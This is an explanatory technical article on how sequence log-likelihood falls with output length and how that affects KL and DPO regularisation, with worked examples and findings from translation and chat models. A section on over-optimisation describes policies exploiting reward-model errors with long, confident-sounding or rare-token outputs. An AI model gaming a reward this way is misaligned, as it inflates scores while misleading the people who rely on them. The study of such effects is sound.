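# Length bias in language-model likelihoods and its effect on likelihood-based regularisation in preference optimisation

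## How does preference optimisation use a model's probabilities?

Likelihood length bias is the tendency of a language model to give short outputs a higher total probability than long ones, which follows from how the model computes the probability of a text. The bias matters because preference optimisation, the stage of training in which developers adjust a model towards the outputs that people prefer, uses the same probabilities. Most methods keep the adjusted model close to an earlier version of itself, and they measure closeness with the two models' probabilities. If those probabilities depend on length, the measure of closeness may too, and a term meant to limit how much training changes the model may also affect how long its answers are. Whether this happens depends on which probability-based quantity a method uses.

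### The probability of a text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. Given a prompt and the output so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Generation ends when the software draws a special end-of-sequence token or when the text fills the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once).

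The probability of a whole output comes from multiplying these next-token probabilities together. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, begins its definitions with this factorisation, known as the chain rule. Write x for the prompt, y for the output, y_t for the token at position t and y_before_t for all the output tokens ahead of it. Products of many numbers below one soon become tiny, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

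log p(y | x) = Σ log p(y_t | x, y_before_t)

This sum is the sequence log-likelihood, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Each probability is at most one, so each term in the sum is at most zero.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the output is "It is Paris", followed by the end-of-sequence token. The calculation below uses invented but plausible probabilities.

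| Token | Probability given everything before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| is | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Paris | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| end-of-sequence token | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Whole output | 0.0855 | −2.46 |

The sequence log-likelihood is −2.46 nats. Dividing by the four tokens, which include the end-of-sequence token, gives an average log-likelihood of about −0.61 nats per token, or a typical per-token probability of 0.54. Without the end-of-sequence token, the sum would be −1.77 nats, which is the log-probability that the output *begins* with "It is Paris", whether it then stops or continues.

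### Preference pairs and reward models

A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers first train it on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual next step, in which the fine-tuned model produces two answers to the same prompt and a human labeller marks the better one. The prompt, the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l together form a preference pair.

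A reward model turns such pairs into a score. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number R(x, y) for a whole answer. To connect scores with human choices, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of one gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of two gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the gap between two rewards enters the formula, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a given prompt leaves these probabilities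 unchanged, a property that makes DPO possible.

### Reward minus divergence

With a reward model in hand, developers can train the language model to earn high scores. The model in training is the policy, written π, a term that reinforcement learning uses for any rule that selects actions; the action here is a complete output. A frozen copy, usually of the model as supervised fine-tuning left it, serves as the reference model π_ref. The standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

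E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over prompts and over outputs sampled from the policy. The second term is a penalty for leaving the reference model behind. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average gap between the two models' log-likelihoods over outputs that the policy generates:

KL(π || π_ref) = E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)], with y drawn from π

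The regularisation strength β sets the exchange rate between the two terms.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The log-ratios are log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. Weighting each by the policy's probability gives a divergence of 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19 nats. Although a single log-ratio can be negative, the divergence cannot, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

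Language models have too many possible outputs to list, so training code samples some from the policy and uses their log-ratios to estimate the KL divergence. In the classical implementation, developers subtract β times the log-ratio from each sampled output's reward and pass the result to a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

The objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

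π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. The optimal policy is the reference model with each output's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, and β sets how strong the scaling is. If two outputs are equally probable under the reference model and differ by one unit of reward, the optimal policy favours the better one by about 7 to 1 when β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 to 1 when β = 0.1.

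### Best-of-N

There is a way to use a reward model without training the language model at all. In best-of-N sampling, as Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, define it, software draws N outputs from the reference model, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. The reference model's probabilities enter only through the sampling, because an output that the model rarely produces will rarely be among the N candidates. (Some variants add an explicit closeness term to the score.)

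N therefore has a similar role to β. With N = 1, the procedure samples from the reference model, and larger values move the selected outputs further from it. The conventional formula for this distance is KL = log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 3.86 nats for N = 128.

### Why stay close?

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers close to those of the fine-tuned model, which the reward model was trained on and can score accurately. It also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

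Accuracy is the more serious of the two concerns. A reward model is a proxy for what people want, fitted to a limited number of comparisons, and a strong optimiser will exploit its errors. The result is over-optimisation, in which quality improves at first and then declines while the score keeps rising. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting because the policy does get better at the measured task, even on new prompts, but the measure is not quite the right one. His examples include long, confident-sounding answers that score well without helping anybody, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

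Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human judgements in sufficient quantity would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. Its score was the gold reward. They used it to label comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels, and then optimised against the proxies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-N. The gold reward rose at first and later fell. For best-of-N the curve fitted a simple form. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for fitted constants,

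gold reward = d · (a − b·d)

so the gain peaks at d = a/2b and is gone by d = a/b. The researchers settled on this form from data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then tested its predictions in a run up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning followed a related curve with b·log d in place of b·d.

When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty in the same experiments, the gold reward depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The penalty acted like stopping the training early and did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning produces a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N for a comparable amount of optimisation, so the same divergence does not indicate the same amount of optimisation across methods. A policy can drift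 in ways unrelated to reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a good deal while adding little to the KL divergence.

A KL term against a reference policy is still the most popular regulariser as of 2026, according to Lambert, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call a divergence budget the consensus recipe. They study how large that budget should be. In their theoretical model, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy reward model, whichever is smaller. Raising the budget beyond about that logarithm only adds risk. They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-N sampling with N up to 8,192. The square-root-of-logarithm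 curve fitted the peak gold reward closely. Its R² was 0.992 for the smallest proxy, but a plain logarithm reached 0.990 and the two fits could not be distinguished. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, the tests favoured the predicted form. The experiments used no human labellers and did not train a policy, so they support limiting the budget more strongly than they support any particular limit.

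### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 to do without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the exact solution above. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

R(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, as it is a sum over every possible output. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of π* leaves a loss that developers can minimise directly on preference pairs:

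loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

averaged over the dataset. In words: take the preferred answer and work out how much more probable it is under the policy than under the reference model. Do the same for the rejected answer. The loss shrinks as the first shift pulls ahead of the second. Each shift is a log-ratio, and β times the log-ratio is what Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, refer to as DPO's implicit reward.

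Suppose "It is Paris" is the preferred answer and training has raised its log-likelihood from −2.46 under the reference model to −1.86, a log-ratio of 0.60. The rejected answer's log-likelihood has fallen from −7.10 to −7.50, a log-ratio of −0.40. With β = 0.1, the gap in implicit reward is 0.1 × (0.60 + 0.40) = 0.10. The logistic function maps this gap to 0.525, which gives a loss of 0.644. At the start of training, the policy and reference model were identical, so both log-ratios were zero and the loss was 0.693.

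Each training step pushes the preferred answer's log-likelihood up and the rejected answer's down, with a stronger push on pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. The loss constrains only the gap between the two log-likelihoods, and Lambert notes that in practice both answers often become less probable, with the rejected one falling further.

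DPO has no separate KL term, and in its basic form it never samples from the policy during training. It keeps the policy close to the reference model through β and log-ratios computed on a fixed set of answers. Dropping the reward model does not remove over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for gold reward and reports that the curve from the reinforcement-learning experiments also describes DPO-type methods, with half the error of a quadratic fit.

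### Three quantities that look alike

The formulas above contain three quantities that are easy to confuse because all are built from terms like log p(y | x). The sequence log-likelihood, log π_ref(y | x), is computed for one output under one model; for "It is Paris" it was −2.46 nats. The KL divergence compares two whole distributions and is not defined for a single output; in the two-output example it was 0.19 nats. The log-ratio, log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), compares one output under two models; in the DPO example it was 0.60 for the preferred answer. The terms are also used loosely. For example, sample code in Lambert's book stores the log-ratio of a sampled output in a variable whose name means "approximate KL". The three quantities behave differently as outputs get longer, so a regulariser's effect on length depends on which of them it contains.

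## Why do shorter outputs get higher probability?

The probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities, each below one, so it falls quickly with length. If answers have an average log-probability of −0.5 nats per token, equivalent to a probability of about 0.61 for each token, a 20-token answer has a sequence log-likelihood of −10 and a 200-token answer has −100. The short answer is then e^90 (about 10^39) times as probable as the long one, regardless of the quality of either.

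Each token added to an unfinished text lowers the text's probability, because a neural model never gives a token a probability of exactly one (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019, *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*). But cutting an answer short does not always make it more probable, because a complete output also contains an end-of-sequence token, which may be very improbable at the earlier point. Neubig (2017) explains in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* that the position of this token fixes the length of the sentence, so the product of the token probabilities is a joint probability of the words and the length.

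The answer "It is Paris" had a sequence log-likelihood of −2.46 nats. If the model stops after "It is" instead, the two words contribute −1.72. If the end-of-sequence token then has a probability of one in 100,000, it contributes another −11.51, for a total of −13.23. This makes the shorter output about 48,000 times less probable. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) describes the same thing in machine translation, where a search procedure that has to stop at a fixed length often returns a sentence cut off in the middle, although the model gives such an ending a low probability.

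So the e^90 gap is between complete, ordinary answers of different lengths. Does a gap that large mean something is wrong with the model?

### Rarity and miscalibration

"Shorter outputs get higher probability" can mean two things. One is that any single long text is less probable than a typical short one, which is true even under a perfect model. The other is that the model gives short outputs too much probability in total, so it would produce them more often than it should. This second case would be an error, called miscalibration here.

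A perfectly calibrated model can still give each long text a very low probability. If typical texts carry h nats of surprise per token, each typical text of length L has a probability of about e^(−hL) among texts of that length. Together these texts account for nearly all the probability at that length, so there must be about e^(hL) of them. At 0.5 nats per token, there are about 22,000 typical texts of 20 tokens and about 3 × 10^43 of 200 tokens. Suppose people answer a question in 20 tokens half the time and in 200 tokens the other half, and a model reproduces this behaviour perfectly. The model gives each group of answers a total probability of one half, but a typical short answer is still about e^90 times as probable as a typical long one, because the same total is divided among far more long answers.

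The same point in symbols:

log p(y | x) = log P(length L | x) + log p(y | x, length L)

Miscalibration is an error in the first term. Individual long outputs are rare because of the second term, which falls by about h nats with every token. If the model gave the short answers a total probability of 1% and the long ones 99%, the gap between individual answers would shrink only from 90 nats to about 85. A model can write long answers nearly all the time and still give each one a far lower probability than a short answer. So better training of the reference model would not remove likelihood length bias, and a regulariser that scores single outputs by log π_ref would be affected by this decline with length even if the model were perfect.

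(The total over all lengths equals one only if generation is certain to stop eventually. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, uses the term "tight" for models that meet this condition, which the usual model families do.)

The count of e^(hL) texts is an approximation from information theory, and Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved a version of it for language models. The entropy of a next-token distribution is the expected surprise of a token drawn from it. They proved that as a text sampled from a model gets longer, its average surprise per token converges to the average entropy of the next-token distributions along that text. They checked this on texts sampled from GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, drawing each token from the 100 most probable ones. The average surprise stayed within two standard deviations of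 the predicted value in every text they plotted.

Their theorem allows entropy to differ between texts, and the differences can be large. Mudireddy and colleagues also scored a passage from *Alice in Wonderland*, which Llama 3.1 8B had evidently memorised. The average entropy was 0.11 bits (0.08 nats) per token, and the actual surprise was lower still. At that rate, 200 tokens of the passage have a total surprise of at most about 15 nats, the same as 30 tokens of ordinary text at 0.5 nats per token. Length dominates the sequence log-likelihood only when the texts being compared have similar surprise per token.

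### The evidence from machine translation

Most of the evidence for miscalibration comes from machine translation, where researchers encountered the problem early. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) quotes Peter Brown and colleagues, who complained in 1990 that their formula improperly favoured short English strings. Designers of statistical systems in that era compensated by adding a bonus for each word. Researchers hoped that neural systems would learn the right length from data.

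Length matters more in translation than in chat because translation software usually searches for the most probable output (the mode) instead of sampling. The standard method is beam search, which extends every partial translation at each step and keeps the k most probable results. A larger k, or wider beam, makes the search more thorough and should give better translations.

Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, found that a wider beam gave worse translations. With a beam of 10, their Russian–English system produced translations 90% as long as the human references. With a beam of 1,000, the figure was 31%, and 37.3% of the translations were empty, containing only the end-of-sequence token. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation, fell from 24.9 to 3.7. The wider beam found more probable translations, but they were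 shorter. Adding a tuned bonus for each word raised the wide beam's BLEU to 25.7 and its translations' length to 102% of the references.

Murray and Chiang trace the problem to local normalisation, the requirement that the model's next-token probabilities add up to one at every step. If the model gives too much probability to the opening of a translation, later steps cannot correct this, because they only divide that probability among the possible continuations. They illustrate this with a toy system that translates *un hélicoptère* word by word. The first word, *un*, does not determine whether "a" or "an" will be right. Suppose the system gives them 0.6 and 0.4 (the numbers are invented). If "helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird" are equally likely after "a", each phrase gets 0.2. Only "autogyro" can follow "an", so "an autogyro" gets the full 0.4 and becomes the most probable translation.

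An output that stops too early is an extreme case of this effect. Nothing follows the end-of-sequence token, so a premature ending keeps its probability, while every longer translation loses more with each added token. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence about British rowers winning Olympic gold, the empty translation has a score of −10.1 and ranks 622nd among the candidates at the first step. By the third step, the correct translation has fallen below −10.1. A beam of 10 discards the empty translation at the first step, even though it would have had the highest final score.

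This account explains why the error persists once the model overestimates the probability of stopping, but not why the model overestimates it. Local normalisation is not an error in itself, since the chain rule is exact and even the true distribution of translations factorises this way.

Stahlberg and Byrne then measured how often the shortest possible output, the empty translation, is the mode. They replaced beam search with an exact search that is guaranteed to find the mode. It explores one partial translation at a time and abandons it once its score drops below that of the best complete translation so far, because scores only fall as a translation grows. On 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German, the mode was the empty translation for 51.8%, including nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Exact search got a BLEU of 2.1. Beam search with a beam of 10 got 30.3 and missed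 the mode for 57.7% of the sentences.

The result held across architectures. The most probable output was empty for 47.7% of sentences with an older recurrent network, 41.2% with a convolutional one and 25.8% with a larger and better-tuned Transformer. Ruling out very short outputs did not help much. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the new most probable outputs were not far above that limit. But when they fixed the length to that of the human reference, on the part of the test set where this was feasible, exact search reached a BLEU of 37.9, against 37.0 for beam search. This suggests that the model ranked translations of equal length quite well and that its scores were misleading only when the search compared different lengths.

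Shi and colleagues asked why training had not removed the problem, given that their data contained no empty translations. They found two causes. The first is label smoothing, a common technique that trains the model to give the correct token a probability of, say, 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over the rest of the vocabulary. This makes models less overconfident, but it also slightly lowers the probability of every token in a correct translation. In their German–English system, the average log-likelihood of a reference translation was −0.40 nats per token without smoothing and −0.51 with it. Without smoothing, a 20-token translation therefore scores about −8.0, which is higher than the empty translation's −8.94. With smoothing, it scores about −10.2, which is lower than the empty translation's −9.41. The empty translation becomes more likely once the correct translation is longer than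 about 22 tokens without smoothing, or about 18 with it.

Smoothing made empty translations more common but was not their main cause. With a beam of 512, the German–English system gave empty translations for 52.5% of test sentences with smoothing and 43% without it.

The other cause is that every sentence ends with the same token. The model computes a token's probability from the product of two vectors, one for the current state of the network and one fixed vector for the token. Because the end-of-sequence token has to be highly probable in the many different states where a sentence can end, its vector also gives it some probability in states where it should have almost none. At the first position of a translation, the end-of-sequence token was almost 4,000 times as probable as the least probable word, although it never appeared there in the training data.

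To test this explanation, Shi and colleagues gave sentences of different lengths different end tokens, 512 in all. The log-probability of stopping immediately fell from −9.41 to −30.7 nats, and empty translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. They also switched off label smoothing for the new tokens, which slightly confounds the comparison, but smoothing alone could not account for a drop of that size. In another experiment, they made translation length more predictable by keeping only the training pairs with the most common length combinations. Empty outputs in the English–German system fell from 42.5% to 20%, and to 1% with a stricter filter. Even with separate end tokens, however, the German–English translations were only 74% as long as the references.

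This is good evidence of miscalibration, since a model that has never seen an empty translation should give it essentially no probability. It is also evidence that the error is tiny, because a log-probability of −9.41 corresponds to a chance of about one in 12,000. Sampling from this model would almost never produce an empty translation, but any procedure that finds the highest-scoring output would choose it. This difference between sampling and ranking also matters for preference optimisation, which does both.

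### What the modes of language models look like

Even a perfectly trained model can have an empty output as its mode. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) show this with a simple calculation in *MAP's not dead yet*. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction ε of the training examples have one of 10 bad outputs in place of a good one. A perfectly trained model gives each good translation a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so the good translations are more probable as long as ε is below one third. If the input is instead a scientific paper with 2^100 equally good abstracts, each bad output becomes more probable than any good abstract once ε exceeds about 8 × 10^−30. If one training example in a trillion is bad, the mode of the perfect model is a bad output, even though the model produces one only once in a trillion draws.

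A little noise in the data can have the same effect as an error in the model. There are so many good outputs that each has little probability, so almost any output that is always the same, such as an empty output or a copy of the input, can be more probable than any one of them.

Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search to models with 7 billion parameters and used it to find the most probable response to each of 1,000 instructions. For LLaMA-7B, a base model without instruction tuning, that response was empty for 70.7% of the instructions. The rate was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions or to chat. The rate presumably fell so far because every fine-tuning example contained a full response.

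The non-empty modes also had problems. Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt, LLaMA's often repeated the prompt, and Alpaca's was a placeholder for no output on 46 of the 1,000 prompts. A repeated prompt can be long, so shortness is not the only flaw that exact search reveals. As the counting argument predicts, most of the prompts for which LLaMA had a non-empty mode were factual questions with a single answer, and the prompts for which the fine-tuned models had empty modes were mostly open-ended.

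There is a further reason to think that empty modes arise largely because any single good translation has a low probability. Yoshida and colleagues found that longer source sentences led to empty modes more often, as Stahlberg and Byrne had. Yet the probability of the empty translation fell as the source got longer, only more slowly than the probability of any single good translation. If the cause were a growing overestimate of the empty translation, its probability should have risen. In the LLaMA family, too, the probability of an empty output declined or stayed roughly level as the reference answers got longer.

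They then searched for the most probable output of a given length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing at a tourist site in Thailand, their translation model gave the following.

| Required length in tokens | Sequence log-likelihood | Content of the most probable translation |
|---|---|---|
| Any | −7.91 | Nothing (empty output) |
| 4 | −9.22 | The four deaths, without a full stop |
| 6 | −9.77 | The four deaths, with a full stop |
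| 8 | −10.37 | The deaths and the country |
| 10 | −10.63 | The deaths, the country and the cause |
| 12 | −9.60 | The deaths, the country, the cause and the tourist area |

The empty translation is the most probable, but by only 1.3 nats, and probability does not simply fall with length among the others. The 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", is the most complete and is more probable than the best translations with 6, 8 or 10 tokens. A slope of half a nat per token describes typical outputs, but the slope can be much flatter among the most probable outputs of each length, and here it even reverses.

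It is uncertain how far these results carry over to current models. The models in these searches date from 2023 or earlier and are small by 2026 standards, and Yoshida and colleagues say they cannot tell exactly how other models would behave. The drop from 70.7% to 7.7% suggests that fine-tuning can remove most empty modes. But the counting argument does not depend on a model's size or age, so there is little reason to expect a better model's mode to resemble one of its typical answers to an open-ended question.

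### What instruction tuning should change

Training a model to answer questions should affect the length bias in two ways. If the model becomes more certain of each token, surprise per token falls, so total surprise grows more slowly with length. If the model learns how long answers usually are, it should stop giving too much probability to endings in the wrong place.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measure the first effect in *LLM Probability Concentration* using the branching factor, the exponential of a model's average entropy per token. A branching factor of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Instruction tuning and preference training together typically divide the branching factor by two to five, and by up to ten at the beginning of an answer.

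The logarithm of the branching factor is the average entropy in nats, which for long samples is close to the surprise per token. Yang and colleagues' results can therefore be converted into the rate at which log-probability falls as a text gets longer. One set of publicly available models they tested on a story-writing task includes a checkpoint from every stage of training. The last column below assumes that the rate is constant throughout the text.

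| Stage of training | Branching factor | Nats per token | Gap between 20 and 200 tokens, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.05 | 1.40 | 252 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.35 | 0.85 | 154 |
| After DPO or PPO | 2.17 | 0.77 | 139 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the stage that usually supplies the reference model, the slope in this example is about 40% flatter than in the base model, but the remaining gap of 154 nats is still very large. Whether supervised fine-tuning or DPO lowers the branching factor more varies between models. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

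These measurements of the slope are indirect. Yang and colleagues sampled only from the most probable tokens making up 90% of the total probability, which lowers the entropy. They also measured each model on its own outputs, whereas a regulariser may have to score answers the model didn't write. The direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, but the exact slopes can't be read off the table.

Nor is the slope constant within an answer. The branching factor usually declines as the text goes on, in base models and tuned models alike. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an output with random tokens. The branching factor jumped and then declined again as the model continued from its own text. The decline therefore seems to come from the way a model conditions on what it has already written, and instruction tuning mostly sets the level. *On the Step Length Confounding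 in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports the same tendency for responses that a model scores: tokens near the end have higher log-probabilities than tokens near the beginning, with a steady rise in between. Each extra token still lowers the sequence log-likelihood, but by less and less. (The average per token can then be higher for long responses, which complicates any attempt to correct the bias by dividing by length.)

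Researchers have studied learned answer lengths with probes, which are simple statistical models fitted to a language model's internal activations to see what information they contain. *LARFT* (2026) uses the activations at the first generated token to predict the length of the finished response. The early layers contain almost no usable information, but the prediction becomes much more accurate from around layer 10. *How Much is Left?* (2026) predicts the number of tokens still to come, using instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On natural-language datasets, the probe's error was between 0.57 and 0.88 times that of a statistical baseline. When the model wrote "Wait", a sign that it was about to reconsider, the predicted remaining length rose by more than 70 tokens on average. The activations also seem to affect length causally, since pushing Llama 3.1 8B along the direction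 the probe found made its answers to maths problems longer, and pushing it the other way made them shorter.

So these models have at least some of the information they would need to avoid stopping too early, but the fact that a probe can predict an answer's length does not show that the model uses this information well enough to get the lengths right. A direct test would sample many answers from the model's unmodified probabilities and compare their lengths with those in the training data. If short answers were more common in the samples, the model would be miscalibrated. The probability of an individual answer would fall steeply with length whether or not the model was miscalibrated.

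## How is the bias measured, and how strong is it?

Researchers have measured likelihood length bias as a correlation between the length of an output and its probability. The procedure has four steps.

1. For each prompt, sample many outputs from the reference model, typically a hundred or more.
2. Calculate each output's sequence log-likelihood under the reference model, including the end-of-sequence token.
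3. For each prompt, calculate the correlation between length and sequence log-likelihood across the outputs.
4. Average the correlations over all prompts.

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1. A value near −1 means that longer outputs almost always have lower log-likelihoods, and a value near 0 means that length and log-likelihood have no consistent relation. Spearman's coefficient, written ρ, uses only the order of the values. It replaces each value by its rank and compares the two sets of ranks. With n outputs, no ties, and d for the difference between an output's two ranks,

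ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose a model produces five answers to one prompt, with the following invented values. Length and log-likelihood are ranked separately, each from lowest (rank 1) to highest.

| Answer | Tokens | Sequence log-likelihood | Length rank | Likelihood rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | −9 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| B | 30 | −14 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 55 | −31 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
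| D | 90 | −27 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 160 | −70 | 5 | 1 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 38, so ρ = 1 − 228/120 = −0.9. It would be exactly −1 if answer D, which is longer than C, were not also more probable.

### Choices that change the answer

Two researchers can follow these steps on the same model and get quite different numbers.

Pearson's coefficient, r, uses the values themselves and measures how close they lie to a straight line. For the five answers, it is −0.96 with log-likelihoods but only −0.55 with raw probabilities. Answer A is about 150 times as probable as B and 66 million times as probable as D, so on the raw scale every answer except A is close to zero, and the differences among them barely affect Pearson's coefficient. Spearman's coefficient is −0.9 on both scales because taking logarithms doesn't change the order.

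Pearson's coefficient on raw probabilities understates the length bias more as the number of samples grows. If one output in a pool of n has nearly all the probability, the coefficient is about z/√(n − 1), where z is that output's length minus the mean length, in standard deviations. With 128 outputs and a most probable output two standard deviations shorter than average, the coefficient is about −0.18, even if log-likelihood falls at a constant rate as length increases.

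The relevant correlation between length and log-likelihood is the one within each prompt, because preference optimisation compares answers to the same prompt. Some researchers instead pool the outputs for all prompts and calculate a single coefficient, which mixes differences between answers with differences between questions. Suppose one prompt asks for a famous passage that the model has memorised, and the answers have 180, 200 and 220 tokens and log-likelihoods of −14, −16 and −18. Another prompt asks for an original slogan, and the answers have 8, 10 and 12 tokens and log-likelihoods of −20, −25 and −30. Within each prompt ρ is −1, but for the six answers together it is +0.54, because the passage is longer and more predictable than the slogans.

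**Temperature and top-p.** These settings determine which outputs enter the pool. A temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so values above 1 make improbable tokens more likely. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. A high temperature makes answers more likely to become incoherent and run on, which adds long, very improbable outputs to the pool and strengthens the correlation. Top-p sampling excludes many of the tokens that would start such an answer. Whatever the sampling settings, the score in step 2 should use the model's unmodified probabilities if the regulariser being studied uses them.

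Tokens are the natural unit of length because the sequence log-likelihood has one term per token. Character counts are a fair substitute in ordinary prose but a worse one in code, numbers or the garbled text produced by sampling at high temperatures, which can take many tokens for few characters.

Samplers cap the number of tokens, and an output that reaches the cap has no end-of-sequence token. Its score is therefore the total probability of all texts that begin this way, which is higher than the probability of any one of them. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) treats the capped sampler as a different model, which assigns this total probability to the cut-off text, so its probabilities still add up to one. But cut-off outputs score higher than complete outputs of the same length would, and they all have the same recorded length, however long they would have become.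 Both effects tend to weaken the measured correlation.

Whether to count repeated outputs is a similar but smaller issue. Short answers are the most likely to appear several times in a pool, so counting each distinct text once reduces their weight.

### Published measurements

The highest figures come from Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*. They used Mistral 7B SFT β, a 7-billion-parameter model that, like a typical reference model, has had supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt they sampled 128 outputs of up to 256 tokens at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, and from the harmlessness and helpfulness halves of an Anthropic dataset of conversations. They calculated how an output's probability was related to its length and to its score from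 Eurus-RM-7B, the reward model they used as the gold reward.

| Dataset | Length and probability | Probability and gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | −0.877 | −0.224 |
| Harmlessness | −0.924 | 0.088 |
| Helpfulness | −0.854 | −0.097 |

On all three datasets, ordering the outputs from most to least probable came close to ordering them from shortest to longest. Ichihara and colleagues suggest this is one reason that a best-of-N variant that penalises improbable outputs performed poorly.

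They do not say which coefficient they used for this table, or whether they calculated it within each prompt or across pooled prompts. Elsewhere in the paper they use Spearman's. Pearson's coefficient on raw probabilities could hardly come near −0.9 in pools of 128 outputs, for the reason given above, so they probably used either ranks or logarithms. The uncertainty about pooling matters more, because it leaves some doubt about how well the figures describe answers to the same question.

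*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* reports within-prompt figures, most of them much lower. The researchers used log-likelihood to measure quality when selecting varied sets of answers, and they checked whether they were really selecting for length. They sampled from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 9-billion-parameter chat model from Google. The two tasks were GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and Ambrosia, a set of ambiguous questions that the model has to turn into database queries. They measured length in characters and counted each distinct output once.

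The result depended heavily on the task and temperature. For database queries at temperature 1.5, the average within-prompt Spearman correlation was −0.82, similar to the Mistral figures. For the maths problems, and for database queries at temperature 1.0, the average was between −0.25 and −0.34.

The researchers then repeated the calculation on the shorter half of each pool. At temperature 1.5 the correlation shrank from −0.82 to −0.26, and in the other two cases it almost disappeared (−0.02 to −0.06). They conclude that the relation comes from a tail of long, low-quality outputs. At temperature 1.5, the longest fifth of the outputs averaged 2,742 characters and only 0.5% of them were queries that ran, compared with 155 characters and 71% for the shortest fifth.

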